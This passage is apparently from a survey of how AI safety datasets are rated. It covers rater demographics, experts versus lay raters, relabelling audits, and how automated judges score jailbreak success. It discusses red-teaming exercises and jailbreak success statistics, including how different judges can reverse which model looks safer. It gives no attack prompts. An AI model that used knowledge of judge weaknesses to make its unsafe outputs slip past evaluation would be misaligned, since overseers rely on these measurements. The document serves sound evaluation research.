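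Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) found small average differences between groups in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. They express each difference as the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. With about 32,000 ratings, even the age difference was statistically significant, but it has no practical importance.

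Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, simulated the small panels that real projects use. They drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and noted which images only one panel would flag as unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images noted in at least half of the runs. Of the 450 bias-related images, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that the other panel passed. For each type of image, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 that panels of men passed.

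The composition of the panel reliably changed a few labels in a hundred. The effect may be smaller in a typical dataset, because the team chose images on which earlier raters were split. But a few percent is enough to reverse a comparison between two models whose failure rates differ by two or three points, if a different pool rated each model.

Raters answered two questions about each image: how harmful they found it, and how harmful other people would find it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, compare the average scores:

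| Raters | Harm to oneself | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

Every group thought that others would find the images more harmful than they did. The gap between Black and white raters is 0.39 on the first question and 0.19 on the second, and the gap between women and men is 0.21 on the first and 0.08 on the second. Readers therefore can't judge how much raters' backgrounds matter if a dataset lists those backgrounds but not the exact question raters were asked.

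Wang and colleagues tested whether women and non-white raters gave higher scores because more of the images depicted people like them. They removed 350 sexual or gender-related images and compared women with men again, then removed 200 images about race or nationality and compared white with non-white raters. Both differences stayed almost the same, so depiction was probably not the main reason.

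The raters' written comments suggest that some disagreement had little to do with values. The instructions told raters to focus on the image, but some judged the prompt as well. Some also took a distorted face as a sign of pain or found it disturbing in itself, while others saw only a technical flaw. These raters understood the task differently, and recruiting a more diverse pool would not fix that. The comments don't show how common such confusion was, because a third of the raters wrote none.

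### Matching raters to the people under attack

Another approach is to choose raters from among the people the harm would affect. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming exercise at Google DeepMind that produced 8,360 conversations. Each red teamer received a rule to try to make the chatbot break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, such as Hispanic women. The researchers then tried to have members of that group rate the conversation, expecting them to recognise insults that outsiders miss.

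Two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explained their reasons in writing. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person from the same group read both explanations and gave another rating with reasons. The project kept all three ratings. Weidinger and colleagues found that these arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side. The researchers did not test whether arbitration made the labels more accurate, but an outsider with the full record could see the reasons behind each disputed label, which a majority vote would not show.

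The paper's headline result is that members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, and outsiders in 30%. But its table gives 39% for outsiders. Even that seems too low, because the same table gives an outsider rate of 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, so the combined rate should also be 41%. The real gap may be about four points instead of 15. The gap was clearest for hate speech (50% against 41%) and not statistically significant for stereotypes (44% against 41%). The paper also gives the number of red teamers as 227 in one place and 286 in another.

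The two sets of raters also seemed to apply different standards. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Matching raters to the targeted group can therefore change which failures a test finds, even if the overall rate barely changes.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested matching red teamers to the group their attacks targeted. Members of the group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders carried out the other half, with no significant difference in success. This is only one test of one chatbot, but it gives little reason to think that a red teamer's race or gender matters as much as a rater's.

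### Other countries and languages

Most of these raters lived in the United States or Britain. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) looked for safety datasets that record both raters' demographics and where they come from. A search for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety" at major conferences, together with the citations of well-known papers, produced 1,062 candidates, of which only eight qualified. Many of the candidates were probably not rating datasets at all, so this doesn't mean that over 99% of safety datasets omit the information. But eight is still a small number for a whole field, and it includes DICES and the image study.

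Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They estimate that roughly 10% of the items in these datasets are culturally sensitive, meaning that they would be marked safe under a single worldwide label even though raters from one zone consider them unsafe.

Newer projects recruit raters locally. In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,448 prompts for Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, each pairing a short question with a picture. Local raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately. For example, advice to pack an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore is unsafe because e-cigarettes are illegal there. Advice to give someone a clock is safe but inappropriate in Chinese culture, because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral.

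Agreement among the three raters of each response varied widely by country. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91 to 1.00 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. A value near 1.00 is surprisingly high for judgements about taboos, so an auditor would want to know whether those raters had worked independently.

The Korean results show why a dataset's documentation needs to describe each rater pool separately. Alpha was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones, but different people rated the two sets. Nine raters from a commercial vendor, with a median age of 35, judged the English prompts, and nine of the project's co-authors, eight of them graduate students, judged the Korean ones. The difference could come from the raters or from the language, since Korean phrasing might bring out cultural disagreements that don't show up in English. Readers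 know that both explanations are possible only because Parrish and colleagues described both pools.

Their other descriptions are less complete. They report religion for raters in India but not in Singapore. For Singapore and the Korean vendor pool, they relied on a voluntary survey that 34 of 107 contributors answered.

Other multilingual studies have too few raters to separate culture from personal opinion. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) has 15 rater submissions across 11 languages, one or two per language. The raters endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "benign" ones. This is a reason for caution about the benign labels, but it can't show that speakers of one language are stricter than speakers of another. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages, raters agreed less on "sensitive" items than on safe or harmful ones, partly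 because the project labeled items "sensitive" when raters had no majority.

### How much demographics explain

Demographics usually explain only a small part of why raters differ. Saakyan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to all eight of their datasets and measured how much the variance in raters' strictness fell when they added information about the raters. Adding age, gender and ethnicity reduced this variance by 5.25% on average, and adding cultural zone instead reduced it by 5.08%. Both effects were statistically significant in six of the eight datasets.

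*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with 100 people who each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Race was not among the traits that the model selected as useful predictors. Experience of online abuse was one of the strongest predictors, but few datasets record it.

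Li and colleagues reply that rater traits could never explain much, because most of the variation lies between prompts. That is reasonable, but their model may overstate how certain the traits' effects are. It has an offset for each prompt but none for each rater, so it treats one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about the effects of that person's traits. Homan and colleagues' rater offsets are meant to prevent this mistake.

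Attitudes may predict ratings better than demographics do. *Who and What?* (2026) analyzed toxicity ratings and found that only two rater characteristics predicted them in every split of the data: whether the rater was fine with seeing the post being rated, and whether the rater thought a website should remove it. But these questions are so close to asking whether the post is toxic that the result is almost circular.

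Raters within the same group also disagree. In the image study, overall agreement was only 0.24. Rastogi and colleagues (2025) divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agreed more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters and nearly 1.4 for Black raters in Generation Z, the highest of any group. If their agreement with outsiders was close to the overall figure, Black raters in Generation Z agreed with one another at only about 0.33. A single Black rater on a panel therefore cannot represent Black raters as a group.

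The average effect of race can still be small despite cases like the lynching example. In a pool divided equally between Black and white raters, race explains only about 12% of the variation in ratings of that conversation, even though it changes the majority label. If one conversation in 20 had a gap that large and the others had none, race would explain about 0.6% of the variation in an average conversation. A researcher could then correctly report that race hardly matters overall, even if a test of racist content gave the wrong answer for many of its items.

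Most of the studies that found group differences come from overlapping teams at Google, often using the same ratings. Independent teams would need to repeat these studies with more people in each group to settle how common large differences are.

### What demographic fields are good for

If a dataset links each rating to the rater's background, an auditor can test whether a skewed pool affected a result. The auditor calculates the share of "unsafe" votes in each demographic group, reweights the groups to match the model's users, and counts how many labels change. A summary such as "52% of raters were women" shows a skew but not whether the skew affected the result. The anonymous survey for Anthropic's 2022 dataset has the same limitation.

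Demographic fields are no substitute for individual ratings that carry a persistent code for each rater. With those codes, an auditor can measure how strict each person was, including the roughly 95% of the variation that demographics don't explain. A project that can publish either a demographic summary or coded individual ratings, but not both, should usually publish the ratings. But an auditor can't tell from the codes which groups were missing from the pool. If a pool had no Black raters, its members would still disagree about the lynching conversation, but their ratings wouldn't show that Black raters were more likely to call it unsafe.

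Publishing both can threaten privacy, since a rater's age, ethnicity, education and city may be enough to identify them in a small pool. Partly for this reason, Homan and colleagues merged seven people into an "other" category. This protected them but made the group's ratings almost impossible to interpret. Where the risk is too great, a project could run the reweighting itself and publish how many labels changed.

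## Comparisons of experts with lay raters and red teamers

Age, gender and ethnicity explain little of why raters differ, and subject knowledge might explain more. In red teaming, "expert" can mean three things. A person with hazard expertise knows the subject of the request, such as chemistry, medicine or law, and can tell whether an answer would work. A person with attack expertise knows how to make models misbehave but may not know the subject. A person with lived experience has suffered the relevant harm, for instance as the target of a stereotype, and may notice an insult that others miss.

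Few people have all three, and the "expert red teamers" in a paper may be people who can get past a model's safeguards but can't judge its answers. Anthropic doubted whether its own crowdworkers could judge the answers they rated about bombs and drugs.

### Two ways to misjudge an answer

Raters who don't know the subject have to judge an answer by how it sounds. They may call a useless answer dangerous because it is full of technical terms and numbered steps, although a chemist would see that the procedure fails. This error lowers specificity. They may also miss a dangerous answer because it sounds dull, which lowers sensitivity. A short correction to one quantity, for example, could help a competent attacker more than pages of menacing prose. If one model tends to write confident nonsense and another gives brief, accurate hints, lay raters could wrongly rank the first as more dangerous.

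Wan and colleagues met this problem when one of them labelled chatbot responses by hand. They note that an annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Their labelling rule avoids part of this problem for requests about weapons or hacking by counting a response that gives steps as a successful attack, even if the steps would not work. Any careful reader can apply that rule, but it measures whether the model complied, not whether its help was dangerous.

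Some medical studies compare experts and lay people directly. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three chatbots answer 30 questions from an online medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The physicians' scores differed clearly between chatbots, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. However, the physicians scored qualities including accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people scored trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness. The study is good evidence that lay trust is a poor guide to safety, but it doesn't show how lay people would have rated harm. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) similarly found that lay people can be persuaded by answers that physicians consider inaccurate.

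In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowdworkers used the same categories. In 48% of the conversations containing replies that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought such a reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% overstates the effect on a final label, since one mistaken crowdworker is enough for a conversation to count, and a majority vote would overrule many such mistakes.

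These results don't transfer easily to weapons or crime, because a factual error usually makes medical advice more dangerous but instructions for a weapon less dangerous. Raters who believe confident errors would therefore underestimate the harm in medical answers and overestimate it in weapons answers, so an auditor can't assume that lay raters are biased in the same direction on both subjects.

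### Chemical and biological experts

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To check the judge, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored two sets of 50 items without seeing the model's name or the judge's score. In the first set, they scored how well a model resisted when an automated attacker pressed it for help in conversation. In the second, they scored how usable the harmful content was in responses to dangerous technical questions.

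The experts agreed well. Kappa for their overall verdicts was 0.71 on the conversations and 0.68 on the responses. The judge, however, scored both sets much higher than they did:

| Average score out of 100 | Three experts | Automated judge | Effect of the judge's higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the model held out | 58.7 | 82.5 | Models look safer |
| How usable the harmful content was | 42.0 | 60.4 | Content looks more dangerous |

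The second row is what one would expect if the judge mistakes useless instructions for dangerous ones. A simpler possible explanation is that the judge rarely gives low marks for anything, since the gap in both sets was largest where the experts gave their lowest marks. The judge ordered the items fairly similarly to the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, and Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models. They had no lay raters, so the results don't show whether untrained people would make the same mistakes as the judge.

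One expert gave the models an average of 51.2 for resisting attacks, while the other two gave about 62 and 63. The same expert gave the harmful content an average of 36.3, while the others gave 46.1 and 43.7. The researchers call this expert "stricter", but a low score on the first measure means that the model was less safe, while a low score on the second means that its output was less dangerous. This expert gave lower scores on both measures but was not consistently more worried about the models than the others were, a pattern that an average of the three experts' scores would have hidden.

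### Experts who disagree

The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) agreed with each other far less. They scored 360 chatbot responses to invented users with mental-health problems on eight five-point scales, after spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. Their agreement was measured by intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the scale. A common minimum is 0.40, and the values in *FUSE* were 0.91 and 0.85.

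The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicide, and least about responses on attention disorders. Interviews suggested why they disagreed. One psychiatrist first considered whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold response would make the user give up on seeking help. The third wanted chatbots to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for "boundaries". The first psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 on that scale, and the third gave 163 of those a 2.

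Jafari and colleagues conclude that such conflicts are about values and that better measurement cannot resolve them. That conclusion seems too strong for this example. A rubric could state whether the reminder is required, and the psychiatrists would then probably agree on whether a response contained it. Someone would still have to choose the rule, but readers could see which rule was chosen.

The low correlations may also exaggerate the disagreement about harm. If nearly all the responses were about equally harmful, there was little real variation for the psychiatrists to agree on, much as kappa falls when one label is rare. In the paper's methods section, 5 is the best score on the harm scales, but the results section treats 5 as the most harmful. The third psychiatrist's averages on the two scales were 4.73 and 4.78, so it is unclear whether this psychiatrist thought the responses were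 almost harmless or almost as harmful as possible.

Two experts also checked an automated judge in Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues' *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as counsellors for simulated clients. Each expert decided independently whether the counsellor had caused harm in each of 100 dialogues, and the researchers set aside neutral answers. They report the judge's percentage agreement, precision and recall against each expert. Only one set of counts fits those figures:

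| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with a clear verdict | 91 | 90 |
| Dialogues the expert called harmful | 82 | 67 |
| Of these, the judge agreed on | 75 | 63 |
| Dialogues the expert called safe | 9 | 23 |
| Of these, the judge agreed on | 4 | 9 |
| Kappa between judge and expert | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The researchers describe the judge's alignment with the experts as strong. The judge flagged most of the dialogues that the experts thought harmful, but also more than half of those that each expert thought safe. The experts also differed from each other: B called 26% of dialogues safe, while A called only 10% safe. Of the 86 dialogues on which both gave a clear verdict, both experts called 62 of them harmful. They can have agreed on at most eight safe ones, so their kappa is about 0.41 or lower.

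Agreement was lowest on subtle harms, such as a counsellor letting a client's false belief about medicine go uncorrected or gently encouraging clients to doubt what they had seen. The experts at first did not notice that one leading question blamed the client. People with relevant training can therefore also miss harm in text that seems dull.

### More experience, different answers

Years of practice can change harm ratings a great deal. In Chiu, Sridhar and colleagues' *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models in Clinical Infectious Disease Consultations* (2025), six doctors rated 160 chatbot answers about real hospital cases. The three specialists had an average of 19.3 years of experience, and the three trainees had 5.3. The specialists called about 55% of the answers harmless, and the trainees about 11%. (The paper prints 27.7% and 5.6%, but these are shares of all 960 ratings, when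 each group gave only 480.)

Chiu and colleagues suspect that the specialists sometimes disregarded inaccurate or conflicting information, but didn't investigate why the two groups differed. The trainees may also have been too cautious. "Doctors rated the answers" would be a true description of both groups, although one rated answers harmless five times as often as the other.

The relationship with experience isn't always steady. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, asked three doctors to look for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines:

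| Doctor's experience | Answers in which the doctor found an error |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 45.7% |
| 4 years | 32.9% |
| 23 years | 55.7% |

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486. With only one doctor at each level of experience, nobody can separate the effect of experience from the habits of the individual. All three did agree that physicians' answers were better than the chatbot's. The chatbots in both studies are from 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but the disagreement between raters is still relevant.

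Reviewers can agree closely about narrow questions. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* reports a kappa of 0.855 for safety ratings of answers about recurrent mouth ulcers.

Agreement also depends on which items the experts label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text labelling outside safety, found that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models disagreed with one another. A kappa from a sample of easy items would therefore overstate the reliability of labels on hard ones.

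### Ratings made up on the spot

Some ratings may not reflect a settled judgement. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people weigh real considerations but form their view from whatever the wording brings to mind, so different wording produces a different view.

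The researchers tested this on the harm ratings in PluriHarms, which run from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

Three pairs are a small sample for estimating a general rate. The researchers also decided themselves which prompts were equivalent, but an engineer should judge whether two technical requests are equally dangerous. A lay rater who scores them differently may have no view about reactors, or may have understood only one version. Hazard experts would presumably rate such prompts more consistently, though the study didn't test this.

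Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent raters, which reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters had given scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers take this as a sign that unstable ratings make content look safer than it is. But part of the link could be mechanical, because a rater who gives almost everything 100 will look consistent. Removing inconsistent raters might therefore make the panel stricter without making it more accurate. The researchers say it is an open question whether such filtering improves the models trained on the data.

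An inexpensive check is to show raters a few items twice, either unchanged or reworded. This would reveal unstable ratings from experts as well as lay people, but it would not catch a rater who consistently applies the wrong standard.

### Skill and lived experience in attackers

Evidence about attackers is more limited. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic asked people who applied to attack its safeguards whether they were new to the work, part-time or hobbyist, or full-time "bug-bounty hunters", who earn money by finding flaws in software. Most of those it invited had some experience. These levels are self-reported, and they describe skill at attacking models, not the ability to judge whether an answer about chemistry is right. Some of the 405 people invited never took part, so those who did may have had a different mix of experience. To test whether experience matters, an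 auditor would need to know the experience level of each attack's author and compare success rates against the same model.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, a group that employers and others often look down on. The participants tried to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like themselves, and 52 of their 82 attempts (63%) succeeded. The researchers describe how participants turned their lived experience of discrimination into attack strategies. But the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that outsiders would have done worse. The STAR exercise, which did compare insiders with outsiders, found no significant difference.

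Kim and colleagues screened applicants more carefully than most projects do. They asked for examples of discomfort that the stereotype had caused, and excluded seven people who showed possible symptoms of traumatic stress. This was sensible, because participants reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, though they also reported a sense of empowerment. The screening may also have left out some of the people discrimination had hurt most, but the paper describes it, so readers can take that into account.

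### Making "expert" checkable

A claim of expertise is easier to check if it names a field narrow enough to compare with the items. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues list their experts' degrees, which include counselling and organisational psychology, so readers can decide how well each suits the task. Jafari and colleagues give their three psychiatrists' subspecialties, years of experience and theoretical orientations, and link the orientations to the ratings. Years of experience are worth reporting because they can be associated with large differences in ratings, as the infectious-disease study shows, but they don't establish which rater is right.

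A screening test is better evidence of expertise than a job title if it covers the hazard being rated and the project publishes the questions, the pass mark and the share of candidates who passed. BeaverTails' test, based on its researchers' own answers, shows that raters had learned the project's rules but gives little reason to think they could recognise a working drug recipe.

The paper should also say what the experts did. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria for judging responses to users with psychosis. The people who applied the criteria agreed substantially, but the researchers leave using domain experts as raters to future work. Having experts write the criteria may be a good use of their scarce time, but it is different from having them rate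 the responses. Expert baselines in model reports can be similarly ambiguous.

Finally, the released data should show which items each expert rated. Suppose three chemists rated 100 of a dataset's 5,000 responses and crowdworkers rated the rest. The statement "Experts and crowdworkers rated the data" would be accurate even though no expert rated 98% of the responses. If the data include a code and field for each rater, an auditor can compare the chemists' labels with the crowdworkers' on any responses both groups rated, and can check whether the chemists saw any of the chemistry questions.

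## Relabelling studies and comparisons of automated judges

An auditor who doubts a dataset's labels can have other people or programs judge the same items. If a label changes, the auditor can't tell from that alone which judgement was right. But if many labels change, any safety claim based on them could change too.

### WildGuardMix prompts, judged again

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel 1,275 prompts from the training portion of WildGuardMix, much of which GPT-4 had labelled. Without seeing the original labels, the students wrote a sentence about what the user wanted in each prompt, then rated the prompt on a four-point scale that the researchers later reduced to "safe" or "harmful". The new label matched the old one for 72.5% of the prompts, while 15.2% moved from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

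The researchers chose borderline prompts, so these figures are not error rates for WildGuardMix as a whole. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the data, ran them on the rest, and kept prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. If such prompts made up 5% of the dataset, for example, relabelling them would change only about 1.4% of its labels.

The students often disagreed with one another too, so these figures are not error rates for the borderline prompts either. Kappa was 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled. If about half of those labels were "harmful", two students would have disagreed on roughly 22% of the prompts, not much less than the 27.5% where the new labels differed from the old. The other 1,050 prompts had only one new rater each, so a third set of raters might well reverse many of the changes.

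Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of prompts with adversarial wording, compared with 7.0% of plain prompts. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that such wording hides harmful intent from automated labellers more than from people. The students' instructions may also have contributed, since people who must describe a user's goal before rating a prompt are more likely to look for a hidden one.

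To find out which labels were more useful, the researchers trained the same safety classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. Its average F1, a score that combines missed harms and false alarms, rose from 0.800 to 0.811 with the students' labels. This small gain is weak evidence that the new labels are better.

The students could also flag a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous, or if they preferred not to label it. Mostly because of these flags, 11.4% of the original 1,946 annotations are missing from the final data. The kappa of 0.55 therefore probably excludes some of the hardest prompts.

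### Looking for errors where a model disagrees

Rechecking only the items on which a model disagrees with the label takes less work. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a tool of the same name that judges content against written policies, reports an audit of this kind. Three human auditors reviewed cases where the tool disagreed with a benchmark's label, and changed the label only if all three agreed with the tool's reasoning. They changed 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat. Requiring unanimity makes the audit cautious, but the auditors considered the tool's reasoning before deciding and may have been swayed by it.

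*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a review of 1,420 apparent failures of a guardrail model by the model's own developers. They blamed the benchmark for 77% of the cases in which the guardrail had passed a prompt labelled harmful, but for only 3% of the cases in which it had flagged a prompt labelled safe. Their examples of wrongly labelled prompts include obvious exaggeration and requests to view public information, and benchmarks may well be too strict about those. But the developers benefit from each miss that they reclassify as a labelling mistake, so someone without that interest should repeat the check without seeing the guardrail's answers.

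Even a fair audit of this kind can only improve the model's score. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's 1,000 labels are wrong, and that a guardrail is right about 90% of the items, with its mistakes unrelated to the wrong labels. It will match 820 labels. An audit of the other 180 will find 90 wrong labels, and correcting them raises the score from 82% to 91%, slightly above the true 90%. The remaining ten wrong labels stay in the benchmark because the guardrail made the same mistakes. If the guardrail was trained on similar labels, it will share more of their mistakes, and the corrected score will be further from its true accuracy.

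An audit outside safety gives a better idea of how often the model is right in such disputes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets that label whether one text is consistent with another. A group of language models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed items without seeing either answer. They found 6% to 21% of all the labels wrong, so the models were right in 28% to 62% of the disputes. Correcting the labels raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to check a label, but not to change it automatically.

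Some relabelling projects also change the definition of harm. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines 32,460 items from nine datasets, including BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, and relabels them using a single list of 15 categories. A label may have changed only because the original dataset used a different rule.

### Telling mistakes from differences of policy

Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label BeaverTails answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers. The researchers infer that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset. This is a rough guess because it assumes that people would disagree across the whole dataset as often as the models did on one category of harm. However, human raters of the larger version of BeaverTails disagreed at a similar rate,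 about 18% of the time.

The same researchers developed a way to work out why raters disagree without asking them. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists everything in the texts that might bear on safety, such as ammunition. After merging similar entries, the researchers had 483 concepts for BeaverTails.
2. A program records which concepts appear in each text, without judging whether they are harmful.
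3. For each rater, the researchers fit a simple set of rules that predicts the rater's labels from the concepts. A text counts as safe unless a rule gives a reason to call it unsafe.
4. They compare the rules of two raters, or of a rater and an expert, and read the ones that differ.

In a test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules for the first copy correctly relied on drug concepts, and those for the second on weapon concepts. The rules are less complete for ordinary raters. On BeaverTails, they covered only 47% to 78% of the answers that a model had called unsafe, depending on which of the five models was the rater.

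Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the 123 people who rated the smaller part of DICES, comparing each person's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even when the chatbot replied safely. They had misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions would help. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe, but the instructions didn't settle whether they were, so more training would only teach raters to take one side.

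A researcher still has to decide whether each rule the method produces reflects a mistake or a defensible view. Rules for groups of people need particular caution. One rule that distinguished college-educated raters combined four conditions, and the researchers illustrate it with a single conversation in which a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. With only 350 conversations, such a rule could easily be a coincidence.

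### Eight judges, one set of answers

Most red-teaming papers leave the judging to programs. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and found classifiers in 39, language model judges in 35, and keyword matching in 14. Some papers combined several methods, and few had their own definition of harm. The instructions to language model judges ranged from a one-line request for a 1–5 score to a detailed set of rules. The review covers major conferences up to June 2025 and papers that describe their work as red teaming, so it leaves out company reports and many jailbreak studies.

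The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to attack two older open-weight models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and gave the models' answers to each of eight judges from the papers. Four of the judges were GPT-4o with different instructions. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 answers to the weaker of two attacks, and counted 48 as successful.

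| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Keyword matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
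| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

OpenAI Moderation matched the human label on 92% of the answers because few attacks succeeded, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the successful ones. All eight judges labelled 918 answers as failed attacks and ten as successful, and they disagreed on the other 112. Those 112 contained 39 of the 48 attacks that humans labelled successful. Only nine successes remained, so at least one of the ten answers that every judge labelled successful was a failure according to the human labels.

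Two of the judges would lead to opposite conclusions about which model is safer. Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable under the HarmBench classifier, though the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Llama 3 appeared more vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation, and that difference was significant. The human labels show little difference between the models, and the other six judges put them within a percentage point of each other.

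The two judges made errors for different reasons. The HarmBench classifier identified 17 of the 22 successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3, mostly because it did not flag fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation. It also received only the answer, without the request, and flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly about bombs or other weapons. Correcting either judge's results with the same pair of error rates for both models would not fix the comparison, because its error rates differ between the models.

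Some of the other disagreements are about what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one version of GPT-4o treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what a request asks and producing something that could cause harm. Keyword matching checks only for a refusal, so it counts the pirate story as a successful attack.

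The success rate also depends on which scores count as a success. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5 without criteria, the rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% counting only 5s, as some papers do.

The second attack was far more effective than the first under every judge, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A reader can therefore trust the ranking of these two attacks without knowing which judge produced it, but would need to know the judge before trusting a ranking of two models that differ by three points.

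All the kappas in the table depend on one researcher's labels. The researcher wrote the rule after a practice round, fixed it before labelling, and did not see the judges' verdicts. But nobody else labelled the same answers, so there is no way to measure how consistently the researcher applied the rule. A judge with a kappa of 0.81 may have scored that high simply because its instructions are close to that rule. Wan and colleagues therefore call the labels a reference point rather than the truth.

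### When judges agree and when they don't

Other comparisons find that the choice of judge can reverse a result. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

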